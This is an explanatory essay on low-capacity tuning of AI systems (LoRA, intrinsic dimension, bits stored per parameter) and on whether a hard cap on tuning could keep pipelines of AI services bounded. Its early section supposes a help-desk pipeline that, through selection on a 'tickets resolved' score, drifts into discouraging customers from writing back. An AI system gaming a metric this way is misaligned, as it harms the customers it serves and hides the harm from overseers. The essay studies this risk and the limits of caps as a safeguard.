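# Low-capacity tuning and how much of the gain from optimizing AI systems it captures

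## The proposal to cap tuning and how its cost is measured

Low-capacity tuning means improving an existing AI system while changing very little of it. The starting point is usually a large language model, a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. Developers first set the weights in a long stage called pretraining, by training the network to predict text. They then adapt the result to particular tasks by adjusting the weights, the prompt (the instructions that go before each input), the demonstrations (worked examples inside the prompt) or, where a product uses several models, which model does which job. The question is how much of the improvement remains when developers may change only a few hundred numbers or a few sentences. Engineers care because small changes take few resources to make and store. The answer also matters for a safety proposal to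 put a hard cap on tuning, a fixed limit that applies regardless of the score, in the hope that an AI system made of many limited parts will stay limited.

### A pipeline and its outer optimization

Many AI products are pipelines, meaning several model calls and tools joined by fixed code. At a software company's help desk, for example, one model call turns a customer's question into a search query, and a search tool returns ten passages from the manuals. A second model call drafts a reply from those passages, and a third checks the draft and either sends it or triggers a new draft.

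*Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) surveys 26 methods for tuning such systems and gives a common notation for them. Each step of the pipeline turns an input X into an output Y = f(X; Θ), where Θ is everything adjustable about that step. Some of Θ is numerical, such as the model's weights, and some is text, such as its prompt. The optimizer has N queries q, each with notes m for marking the answer, and a metric μ that scores the answer using those notes. It looks for the version of the whole pipeline Φ with the highest average score, (1/N) Σ μ(Φ(q), m).

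The metric applies only to the system's final output. Outer optimization tries a change anywhere in the system, scores the results, and keeps the change if the score goes up. DSPy, one of the programs in the survey, runs a pipeline many times and reuses the intermediate outputs of successful runs as demonstrations. MIPRO searches over instructions and demonstrations together, using a statistical model to predict which combinations will score well. BetterTogether alternates between optimizing prompts and optimizing weights. Half of the 26 methods can also change the pipeline's structure by adding steps or reordering them.

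### The worry about systems of services

The case for capping tuning starts from the literature on AI services. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) argued that very capable AI would probably arrive as a large collection of services, with no single agent pursuing its own goals. Rohin Shah, who summarized the report on LessWrong, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The usual example is a translation system, which may need wide knowledge of the world but finishes its job when it produces the translation. Drexler held that a system made of such services need not behave like a single maximizer, even if each service is excellent at its task, because the services can compete with and criticize one another.

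Drexler did not treat this as guaranteed. In discussing his model's risks, he briefly warned that coupled services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and he called for study of the conditions that prevent it. He saw no sharp distinction between rational maximizing and reactive behaviour shaped by blind evolution. Outer optimization resembles evolution because it scores variants on their outcomes and keeps the high scorers. Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) accordingly lists selection pressures among the things that safety researchers should study under Drexler's model.

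Suppose the help desk's score is the share of customers who mark their ticket as resolved. The score rises a little if the query wording brings back soothing passages, if the drafting prompt makes every reply sound final, or if the checker passes confident drafts. After enough rounds of selection, the pipeline as a whole may discourage customers from writing again, even though nobody designed any of the three steps to do this and no single step would look wrong on inspection.

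*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a small formal example of the same thing. In actor-critic learning, a standard design in reinforcement learning, the critic's only objective is to predict accurately the reward an action will bring, and the actor picks actions for which the critic predicts a high reward. Neither has the true reward as its objective, yet the pair acts as if it maximized it. Jørgensen and colleagues call a group a collective agent when one can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. The help desk would qualify if one could predict its replies better from "it minimizes further contact from customers" than from the four job descriptions.

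It is less clear how far the example carries over, because engineers designed the actor and the critic to fit together. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) argues that a system can be highly goal-directed even when its parts are much simpler, but adds that such capabilities depend on properties that designers must provide. The worry about outer optimization is that selecting on results might supply those properties without anyone designing them.

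Drexler also argues that more tuning can make a system safer. Strong optimization for a bounded task narrows a system, he wrote, much as a race car cannot carry a load of passengers. If computation is costly, tuning will remove whatever does not help with the task, including any capacity for elaborate plans. On that view, a cap would weaken a useful constraint. But his conditions are demanding. The objective must be limited in space, time and scope, and it must penalize resource use and unwanted side effects. An objective such as "tickets resolved" penalizes neither. So the disagreement depends largely on which scores developers will actually optimize.

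### The argument for a cap

Call the amount that an optimizer can change the tuned capacity. The argument for capping it then goes as follows:

1. A small tuned capacity gives most of the gain that unlimited tuning would give.
2. A small tuned capacity keeps the composite bounded, because the change has too little room in it to organize the parts around a new goal.
3. Therefore a hard cap on tuned capacity is a cheap safeguard.

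This form of the argument is a reconstruction from the literatures on AI services and efficient fine-tuning, not one author's stated position. Drexler comes close to it in a list of external constraints on AI systems, which includes limits on the scope and quantity of information a component holds. Those limits restrict a component's information, while a cap on tuning restricts how far an optimizer may move the system from its starting point.

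The claim about gains has some initial support. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, an overview of efficient fine-tuning, Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026) cite an experiment on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Training 37.7 million added parameters, about 0.02% of that number, did about as well on the reported tasks as training all 175 billion. The natural explanation is that the model already learned the skills in pretraining and tuning mostly selects among them.

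Ngo and Shah both observed that systems trained end to end, with every part free to adapt to every other, tend to beat systems that people assemble from hand-specified modules. Ngo argued that people do not understand good internal structures well enough to specify them. If much of a pipeline's gain comes from parts adapting to one another in ways nobody could write down, a tight cap could lose that gain. But neither was writing about capped tuning of pretrained language models, so their examples do not show how large any loss would be.

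One problem with the claim about boundedness is that a very short instruction can call up elaborate behaviour that the pretrained model already has. The two premises must also hold at the same setting of the cap. A limit of a few hundred bits might make the help desk harmless but useless, while a limit high enough to recover most of the gain might still allow the harm it was meant to prevent. Selection also happens outside tuning. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that collective systems may emerge from market dynamics among AI services. Customers who choose between a hundred capped help desks are also selecting on outcomes, and capping the tuning of each help desk does not limit that selection.

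### How weights change: LoRA and two kinds of training

For weights, the most common way to keep the change small is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix W, with m rows and n columns, and adds a product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here B is an m × r matrix, A is an r × n matrix, and only B and A are trainable. Together they form an adapter. The number r is the rank, and the constant α sets the scale of the update. Li and colleagues count (m + n)r trained parameters instead of mn. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 parameters. For a matrix of this size, LoRA trains 8,192 parameters at rank 1, or one for every 2,048 in the original matrix, and 131,072 at rank 16.

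Rank-1 tuning can change all 16.8 million entries of the matrix, but because BA is a single column times a single row, the changes to each row of the matrix are multiples of the same row. Applying rank-1 LoRA to two matrices of this size in each of 32 layers trains 524,288 parameters. Getting down to a few hundred takes further restrictions, such as making many layers share the same trained numbers.

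LoRA limits which changes to a model are possible, and the training method determines which of those the optimizer makes. Two training methods matter most. One is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). For an input x and an answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the optimizer lowers the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁). Each term is large when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. The answers can come from people or from the pipeline itself. For example, SiriuS, one of the methods that Lee and colleagues describe, collects the intermediate outputs of high-scoring runs and fine-tunes each model on its own outputs.

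In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at a problem without an example answer to copy. An automatic check scores each attempt, and the optimizer makes the successful ones more probable. This raises the average reward over the model's own attempts, where the reward is often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The method suits mathematics problems with a known final answer and code that must pass tests. At the help desk, it would suit the search step if the records show which manual page solved each old ticket. The reward would then be 1 if that page is among the ten returned. There is no such automatic check for whether the customer was helped.

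Either method can train an adapter alone or every weight of the model. Training every weight is called full fine-tuning, and researchers usually use it as the uncapped run to compare with a capped one.

### The share of the gain recovered

To say that a cap is cheap one needs a measure of its cost. A convenient one is the share of the gain recovered:

share = (capped score − untuned score) / (uncapped score − untuned score)

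Suppose the untuned help desk resolves 40% of tickets, unlimited tuning raises this to 70%, and tuning under a cap raises it to 67%. Capped tuning then captures 27/30, or 90%, of the gain from unlimited tuning.

The figure depends heavily on the untuned score. If someone spends an afternoon improving the prompts before the experiment begins, the starting score might be 60% instead of 40%. With the same two end results, the share drops to 7/10, or 70%. Conversely, an untuned pipeline that fails mainly because its replies are in the wrong format will start very low. Almost any tuning fixes the format, so the cap appears to sacrifice little of the gain. A high share can therefore mean that the early part of the gain was easy, which is useful to know but is weak evidence about the harder part.

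The share depends just as much on how well the uncapped run went. With the same capped system, full fine-tuning with a badly chosen learning rate (the size of each update) might reach only 68%, which would raise the share to 27/28, or 96%. A careful run that reached 75% would lower it to 77%. The share can exceed 100% because, as Li and colleagues note, LoRA sometimes beats full fine-tuning when the full run overfits (fits accidents of the training data). A fair comparison requires tuning the settings of both runs with equal care.

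These scores are also noisy. With 500 test tickets, each has a standard error of about two percentage points. If the capped and uncapped systems are tested on different tickets, the three-point gap between them has a standard error of about three points, so a measured 90% of the gain is hard to distinguish from 80% or 100%.

Even if capped tuning captures exactly 90% of the gain, the loss may be large. If a pipeline's success rate rises from 49% to 99% without a cap and to 94% with one, the share is 45/50, again 90%, but the capped system fails on six tickets in a hundred and the uncapped system on one. That may be tolerable for a help desk, but a sixfold rise in errors would probably rule the cap out for a pipeline that checks drug doses. The losses can also be concentrated in one kind of ticket. If they are mostly tickets about corrupted data, the average would not show that the cap has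 removed the part of the service that customers needed most. And where firms compete on the last few percentage points, each has a reason to drop a voluntary cap.

### Three things a cap can limit

"Little tuning" can mean few tuned parameters, few bits in the final change, or few trials in the search, and a method can be low on one of these measures but high on another.

A cap on tuned parameters is the easiest to measure and enforce, because the developer decides beforehand which parameters are trainable. But it doesn't limit changes to text or code. Of the 26 methods in the survey by Lee and colleagues, 16 do not require fine-tuning any model. An optimizer could rewrite every prompt at the help desk and reorder its steps without tuning any parameters.

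The size of a change can be measured in bits in all of these cases. A change's description length is the number of bits needed to write it down for someone who already has the untuned system. Choosing four demonstrations in order from 500 past tickets takes about 36 bits. Picking one of eight available models for each of the three model calls takes nine bits. An adapter of 8,192 parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up to 131,072 bits. Bits are the better count for comparing weights with prompts, and they also reflect how precisely each number is stored.

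A cap on trials limits how many versions of the pipeline the optimizer may score. Picking the best of 1,000 ready-made candidates supplies at most about ten bits of selection, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The cap restricts tuning less when each trial returns more than a score. In TextGrad, another method from the survey, one language model criticizes the output and others turn the criticism into suggested changes and a revised prompt, so twenty rounds may change the pipeline more than a thousand variations made without feedback. A single training run can also change every weight in a model before anyone has scored the pipeline once.

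The amount of search may matter as much to the worry about composites as the size of what the search produces. The four demonstrations take 36 bits whether a developer picks the first four tickets available or an optimizer compares ten thousand sets and keeps the one after which the fewest customers wrote back.

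## How much information tuning has to store

### One parameter can hold a whole dataset

Capping the number of trained parameters does not, in principle, limit how much information tuning can store, because a single number with enough digits can encode any dataset. Steven Piantadosi's *One parameter is always enough* (2018) shows this with a simple equation that can fit any scatter plot, including a drawing of an elephant, by changing one number. That number has to be extremely precise, as Mother Jones' *how to draw an elephant using trigonometry* (2018) pointed out.

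Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, showed how to build such a number. Scale every data point to lie between 0 and 1, write each one as τ binary digits, and join all the digits into one long binary fraction α. Multiplying α by 2^τ moves the digits τ places to the left, so dropping the whole-number part leaves a fraction that begins with the second data point. Counting the points from zero, point k is

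xₖ ≈ 2^(kτ) α mod 1

where "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the point. The error is always less than 1/2^τ.

For example, the values 0.6875, 0.25 and 0.875 are 0.1011, 0.0100 and 0.1110 in binary. Joining their digits gives 0.101101001110, which is 0.70654296875 in decimal and lies within 1/16 of the first value. Multiplying by 16 and dropping the whole part gives 0.3046875, which is within 1/16 of the second value. Repeating this gives 0.875, the third value. Boué then turns the procedure into a smooth function with one parameter, f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) arcsin √α), which looks much more like an ordinary model.

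The digits of α still hold all the information. Fifty points at eight bits each need 400 bits, or about 120 decimal digits, and 1,000 points need 8,000 bits, or about 2,400 digits. *spfit*, a program that applies Boué's method, fits a record of rising carbon dioxide levels with one parameter about 1,700 digits long. The function captures no pattern, so it is useless for predicting the next measurement. Boué took this as a reason to doubt parameter counts and prefer measures such as description length.

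Developers store an adapter's parameters in a fixed format, often 16 bits each. A 16-bit parameter has at most 65,536 possible values, so it can't hold a dataset. But a rule such as "no more than 100 trained parameters" also has to specify the format, which makes it a limit on the number of bits.

### Counting a change in bits

The standard way to make description length exact is Kolmogorov complexity, which Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use to define memorization. For a tuned change it gives

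L = min { |p| : f(p, θ₀) = θ₁ }

Here θ₀ is the untuned system, θ₁ is the tuned one, f is a decoder agreed on beforehand, and p is a string of |p| bits. L is the length of the shortest string from which the decoder can rebuild the tuned system. No program can compute this minimum in general, but any way of writing down the change gives an upper bound on it. In practice, a cap would therefore limit the number of bits the change takes up in an agreed format.

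The decoder has to stay the same during tuning, or information can enter through it. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) presents TinyLoRA, which multiplies a handful of trained numbers by random matrices to produce changes across a whole model. The matrices do not change during training, so anyone with the same random seed can regenerate them. Thirteen parameters of 16 bits then take 208 bits. If the developer also tries 1,000 seeds and keeps the best, the choice of seed can add as many as ten bits that are not included in the parameter count.

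Choosing among N ready-made options also takes information, at most log₂ N bits. Suppose a pipeline has five modules and a developer can use any of ten models in each. There are 10⁵ = 100,000 configurations, and log₂ 100,000 is about 16.6, so 17 bits are enough to identify the chosen one. If some configurations are more likely to be chosen than others, a code that gives the likely ones shorter names needs fewer bits on average.

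The same counting applies when a search uses earlier results to choose what to try next. Suppose a prompt optimizer with a known random seed learns only whether each new candidate beats the best one so far. After 100 trials there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of answers, and each sequence leads to one final prompt. Anyone who has the optimizer can therefore specify the final prompt in at most 100 bits, even if the prompt is 2,000 words long. If the optimizer instead sees how many of 500 help-desk tickets each candidate resolved, each trial has 501 possible results and supplies up to nine bits. An optimizer that reads the tickets themselves would get far more information per trial.

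### One bit an episode

Reinforcement learning is also a search guided by scores. *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025 by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, uses this to explain why small adapters do so well in reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, every token of the given answer is a target, so the available information grows with the number of tokens. Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, raise the probability of attempts that score above average. Each attempt, or episode, runs from the prompt to the final reward, and the reward is the only information the model gets from outside. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit. An episode can run to thousands of tokens, so reinforcement learning takes in roughly a thousandth as much information per token as supervised fine-tuning.

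The lab also gives a more formal version. After one episode the update to the weights is G = S × Adv. S is the direction that would make the attempt more probable, and Adv, the advantage, is the reward minus the average reward for attempts at the same problem. The model wrote the attempt itself, so S adds nothing to what earlier training had already revealed about the unknown reward function R. This gives

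I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv) ≤ log₂ B

where I is the number of bits that the update reveals about the reward function, H is the average number of bits needed to report the advantage, and B is the number of values the advantage can take. The bound is the same for a model of any size.

In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, has about 3 million trained parameters, almost ten times the number of bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, was trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. Those 5.3 million attempts supplied at most 5.3 million bits. Thinking Machines Lab predicted that training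 a low-rank adapter could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's result.

These ceilings are probably far too high. A pass or fail carries a full bit only when both are equally likely. Each result carries 0.47 bits on average if the model passes 90% of the time, and 0.08 bits if it passes 1% of the time. A model that never passes learns nothing, as the lab notes. The results of the 32 attempts at a problem also carry overlapping information, since anyone who knows the correct final answer can predict all 32 rewards. Specifying that answer to someone who has the model takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the model gives it. That is one bit when p is 1/2 and 6.6 bits when p is 1/100, so all 10,000 problems take between 10,000 and 66,000 bits over that range, however many attempts the model makes.

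If the hardware gives the same results each time, someone who has the untuned model, the problems, the training program and its random seed needs only the list of rewards to rerun the training and recover every changed weight. So even full fine-tuning, which may change all 8 billion weights, has a description length of at most about 320,000 bits (40 kilobytes) on these problems, and a hard cap at that level would not rule it out. The file of a rank-1 adapter is much larger, at 48 million bits, because it stores 3 million parameters at 16 bits each. Description length in the strict sense allows unlimited computation to reconstruct the weights, and a cap on file size does not. Anyone who proposes a cap in bits has to say whether it limits description length or file size.

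### Where the argument stops

The one-bit argument limits how much information training can supply, but a task may need much more or much less. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) describes an artificial problem where the amount needed can be calculated. An agent chooses actions whose rewards depend on a hidden set of numbers, and each unit of expected reward requires at least two nats of information about those numbers (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If each episode supplied one bit, an expected reward of 100 would take at least 289 episodes. No such calculation is available for mathematics problems or help-desk tickets. TinyLoRA shows that the amount needed can be small, since its 13 parameters captured most of the gain on a set of school mathematics problems. The adapter had room for only 208 bits, although its 90,000 training attempts could have supplied up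 to 90,000.

Supervised training supplies more information than reinforcement learning, but much of it is useless for the task. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues argue that nothing in a worked solution separates the method from the incidental wording, so a model trained on it has to learn both. In reinforcement learning, the features that help an attempt succeed correlate with the reward, while the wording varies between attempts and averages out. They offer this as a hypothesis for why supervised training does badly with very few parameters.

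Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured what supervised fine-tuning and GRPO each store in an adapter of the same size. GRPO is a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. They trained a rank-4 adapter with 2.2 million parameters on a small Qwen model, using supervised fine-tuning in one set of runs and GRPO in the other. On three-digit addition, the untuned model got 77% right, and both methods raised that to about 94%.

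Tan and colleagues then estimated how many bits each adapter had stored about the 2,000 sums in its training set. They compared how well the tuned model compressed the answers to those sums with how well it compressed the answers to new ones, and used adapters trained on other sums to correct for any difference in difficulty. The adapter stored about 193 bits with supervised training and about 57 with GRPO.

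They also planted secrets in the training data, such as a two-digit code for an invented user, which a model can produce reliably only by memorizing them. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of that in eight-digit identifiers. GRPO stored none of the information in either. For each code that appeared 64 times in the training set, the model made 1,536 guesses under GRPO, and at most ten were right.

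This qualifies the one-bit argument. A reward can only reinforce answers the model produces, so GRPO could not teach it a code it almost never guessed. In the addition task, the model often produced the right answer by itself, and a rewarded attempt contains the whole answer, however few bits the reward carries. The bound therefore applies mainly to content the untuned model would rarely generate. This offers little reassurance for the help desk, because the model already writes harmful replies from time to time. Tan and colleagues tested only two synthetic tasks, one model and pass-or-fail rewards, so the threefold difference may not hold elsewhere.

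Other kinds of feedback can carry more than one bit. Thinking Machines Lab says its estimate may apply only to policy-gradient methods. For example, an agent that also learns to predict what it will observe could take in much more information from each episode. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) trains a system to write prompts for another model and shows it written critiques of earlier failures. With the critiques, the system converged in less than half as many steps. The paper attributes this to critiques containing much more information about the best prompt than a bare score does, but it assumes this difference and does not measure it. A 100-token critique might hold about 100 bits, though the share that is useful is unknown.

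Training may also fail to make good use of enough capacity. When Thinking Machines Lab trained with large batches of examples, LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not close the gap. The lab suggests this is probably because the product BA is harder to optimize than the full matrix. A capped system may therefore do worse for reasons other than how many bits it can hold.

### How much a parameter stores in practice

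Comparing 320,000 bits with 3 million parameters assumes that a parameter can store about a bit or more. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested this by training models from scratch on invented biographies. Because they had generated every birth date and employer at random, they knew exactly how many bits the facts contained. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Compressing the finished weights to 8 bits each lost nothing, but compressing them to 4 bits reduced storage to 0.7 bits per parameter.

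Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random tokens, which contain no pattern that a model could learn instead of memorizing the data. The models stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the file size increased the amount stored by only 9%. The figure varies between experiments, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) got about 0.78 bits per parameter when it made the same kind of measurement with random labels.

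In all of these models, every weight was trained. Tan and colleagues measured how much information adapters on frozen models stored, again using random data. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, so it held 704 bits. If the tuned model could encode a sequence in 300 bits, the adapter had stored the other 404. The results for a small model with 2.2 million parameters are below, with the totals calculated from the other two columns.

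| Trained part | Parameters | Bits per parameter | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2,215,488 | 3.95 | 8.8 million |
| LoRA, rank 16, all matrices | 196,608 | 3.40 | 668,000 |
| LoRA, rank 5, feed-forward matrices only | 38,400 | 3.06 | 118,000 |
| LoRA, rank 8, attention matrices only | 36,864 | 2.03 | 75,000 |
| LoRA, rank 1, all matrices | 12,288 | 2.39 | 29,000 |
| Soft prompt, 190 vectors | 36,480 | 0.19 | 7,000 |

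A soft prompt, which is a set of trained vectors placed before the model's input, stored less than a tenth as much information as either of the two middle adapters, though it had about as many parameters. LoRA adapters on the feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately, stored 1.5 times as much per parameter as those on the attention matrices, which combine information across tokens. On a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, they stored more than four times as much per parameter, although the attention adapters on that model were sensitive to the learning rate.

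One extra parameter can also greatly increase how much an adapter stores. When Tan and colleagues put the rank-16 adapter on a model with random weights, it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. The model's output scores were so small that no token could get a probability above about 2%. Adding one trainable number that multiplies all the scores raised storage to 3.23 bits per parameter, a total increase of nearly 500,000 bits. This was slightly more than the same adapter stored on a pretrained model, so pretraining does not increase how much random data an adapter can store.

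A rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters can hold about 6 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, roughly nineteen times the ceiling for the run on 10,000 mathematics problems. The margin is smaller for supervised training. A model's total loss on its first pass through a dataset is an upper bound on the bits needed to memorize the dataset, because the model predicts each example before training on it. Thinking Machines Lab estimates this loss at around one bit per token. At that rate, 10,000 worked solutions of 1,000 tokens each would contain up to 10 million bits, more than the rank-1 adapter could hold. But the adapter only has to store what helps with new problems, and the lab says that how to measure that amount is an open question.

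Adapters also have storage limits when they learn real knowledge. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) finds that an adapter of fixed rank fills up as facts accumulate, and that a higher-rank adapter holds more facts before filling up but stores less knowledge per parameter. On random data, by contrast, Tan and colleagues found that storage per parameter rose with rank.

These figures come from ordinary training, so they are lower bounds on what an adapter could hold. Tan and colleagues estimate that an ordinary rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model, with about 40 million trained parameters, can hold 80 million bits, or ten megabytes, of arbitrary data. A cap meant to leave no room for a new goal would have to be far below the adapter sizes engineers use today.

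### Many tasks under one cap

So far each adapter has had one job. A general-purpose assistant has many, and Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, argues that the capacity it needs grows with their number. Suppose several tasks share one internal representation Z of the input, which can carry at most C bits about it. Then

I(Z; Y₁) + I(Z; Y₂) + … + I(Z; Y_T) ≤ C + TC

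Each term on the left is the number of bits Z contains about the correct answer to one task. TC, the total correlation, measures how much the tasks' answers predict one another, and is zero if they are independent. If ten tasks need three bits each, C must be at least 30 bits when their answers are independent, but 18 may be enough when TC is 12 bits.

In a LoRA adapter, the matrix A reduces the input to r numbers, which B then expands, and all tasks that share the adapter have to use those same r numbers. Khan therefore predicts that the rank r must grow roughly in line with the number of distinct clusters of tasks, where a cluster is a group of tasks that draw on much the same information.

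The experiments support only part of this. Khan used BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, to detect twelve emotions in short texts. One adapter shared by all twelve tasks scored 0.744 at rank 4 and 0.682 at rank 32, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate adapters for clusters of similar emotions scored 0.821 at a total rank of 8 and 0.813 at 32. On eight standard language-understanding tasks, the shared adapter scored 0.712 at both rank 2 and rank 32, while clustered adapters with a total rank of 32 scored 0.722. Grouping similar tasks helped, but raising the shared adapter's rank did not, which suggests that a lack of rank wasn't holding it back. Khan did not vary the number of clusters to see how much rank each one requires.

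C also differs from a cap in bits. It limits how much information about each input can pass through the adapter while the system runs, whereas description length counts the information that tuning has stored in the weights. A help desk handling a billing question doesn't need the features that matter for corrupted data, so the same r numbers could serve different purposes on different tickets. Khan allows for this with a version of the inequality in which the task's identity is available to the system, but the weights would still have to store how to handle each task.

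On either count, a limit that preserves almost all the gain from tuning a single-purpose translation service could eliminate much of the gain for a general assistant, if the assistant's tasks have little in common. Suppose 200 bits of tuning are enough for one cluster of tasks and the assistant serves fifty unrelated clusters. It needs about 10,000 bits, whether in one adapter or in fifty small ones with a rule for choosing among them. Under a total cap of 1,000 bits, the developer would have to give up most of the gain on most of the clusters. A cap of 200 bits on each adapter would preserve the gain, but the tuned capacity of the whole system would grow with every cluster the developer adds.

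## Experiments with supervised fine-tuning

### Training along random directions

Early experiments on how few numbers training can adjust used small image classifiers. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, wrote all D weights of a network as one long list θ and restricted training to

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the list of starting weights, z is a short list of d numbers that all start at zero, and P is a D × d matrix of random numbers. Training adjusts only z. Changing one number in z moves every weight in the network, along a random direction specific to that number.

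A toy problem shows why this can work. Take 1,000 numbers and require the first hundred to sum to 1, the second hundred to sum to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten requirements leave a flat region of solutions with 990 dimensions, and a random ten-dimensional slice almost certainly meets it. When Li, Farkhoor and colleagues trained in random slices of growing size, they first reached a solution at ten dimensions, which they call the problem's intrinsic dimension.

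Real networks rarely reach a loss of exactly zero, so the method needs a rule for what counts as a solution. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues first trained the network in the ordinary way to get a baseline. They then repeated the restricted training with larger and larger d, and recorded the smallest d at which accuracy on held-out data reached 90% of the baseline. They had also tried requiring 100% of the baseline's performance, but the resulting d varied widely. It could be nearly as large as D when the baseline was very well tuned, and it could drop sharply when the restriction improved accuracy slightly. The 90% rule gives steadier figures, but it leaves out the last 10% of the baseline's performance, which may require most of the parameters.

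On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, a network with 199,210 weights reached the 90% mark with 750 trained numbers. Among twenty networks of different widths and depths, the largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, yet the intrinsic dimension varied by only about a third. The intrinsic dimension depended much more on the task. When Li, Farkhoor and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that a network could only memorize them, it rose from 750 to 190,000 for one network. For a network with 1.2 million weights trained on ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, they could establish only that the intrinsic dimension was above 500,000.

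These figures are rough. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the chosen tolerance and the optimizer. In its experiments, keeping only a network's largest weights and training them further often achieved a low loss with fewer parameters than training along random directions. A developer who chooses well which parameters to train may therefore need fewer than the random method suggests.

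### Two hundred parameters for a paraphrase test

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to language models, with the pretrained weights as θ₀. They used two yes-or-no tasks. MRPC asks whether two sentences are paraphrases and has about 3,700 training examples, and QQP asks the same about pairs of questions and has about 363,000. For each model and task they ran 100 values of d between 10 and 10,000, with four learning rates for each. They got the lowest figures when they also trained one scaling factor per layer and counted these factors in d:

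| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has 355 million weights. At 32 bits each, the 207 trained numbers take 6,624 bits, which is less than a kilobyte.

Larger models needed fewer trained numbers. Aghajanyan and colleagues found the same trend on MRPC across several other families of models, though these also differed in their training data and methods. Training one kind of model at many sizes would have been a cleaner test but was too expensive. For a controlled test of pretraining, they trained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension on six tasks after every 10,000 updates. The intrinsic dimension fell throughout pretraining and stayed higher for harder tasks. This supports the idea that pretraining supplies the skills and tuning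 mostly selects among them.

The 90% in these results is a share of full fine-tuning's score, which is easier to reach than 90% of its gain. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) lists an accuracy of 90.9% for full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, and nine-tenths of that is 81.8%. But about 68% of MRPC's pairs are paraphrases, so a model that labels every pair a paraphrase scores 68%. Tuning the 207 numbers recovers about 14 of the 23 points that full fine-tuning gains over that baseline, or 60%. The problem is much smaller for MNIST, where guessing among ten digits scores only about 10%.

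These tasks are also very simple. The answer is one of two options, so tuning only has to find a distinction that the model already makes and connect it to the output. A current model can judge paraphrases from a one-line instruction, which leaves almost no gain for tuning to capture. The results do show that a few thousand bits can redirect a pretrained model to a simple task, and the trend with size suggests that this holds for today's much larger models. Sorting the help desk's tickets into billing and technical problems is a similar task to MRPC, but the results provide little evidence about tasks with long outputs, such as writing the replies, where many choices have to be right together.

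### From classification to code and mathematics

Because the intrinsic dimensions were low, Hu and colleagues guessed that the weight changes in fine-tuning also have low rank, and they designed LoRA on that assumption. They tested it on eight classification and similarity tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark, training adapters only on the attention matrices. On RoBERTa-Base, an adapter with 0.3 million parameters averaged 87.2, against 86.4 for training all 125 million weights. On DeBERTa-XXL, which has 1.5 billion weights, an adapter with 4.7 million parameters averaged 91.3, against 91.1 for full fine-tuning.

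LoRA's small lead is weak evidence that it outperforms full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues took the figures for full fine-tuning from earlier papers, so nobody had tuned the settings of both methods with equal care. For RoBERTa-Base, the lead also comes from a single task, RTE, where LoRA scored 86.6 and full fine-tuning 78.7. Without RTE, LoRA averages 87.3 and full fine-tuning 87.4. It is still striking that LoRA did about as well while training 400 times fewer parameters. Hu and colleagues reported that rank 1 or 2 could be enough on GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of 12,288. In a footnote, they acknowledged that hard tasks would inevitably need more trained parameters.

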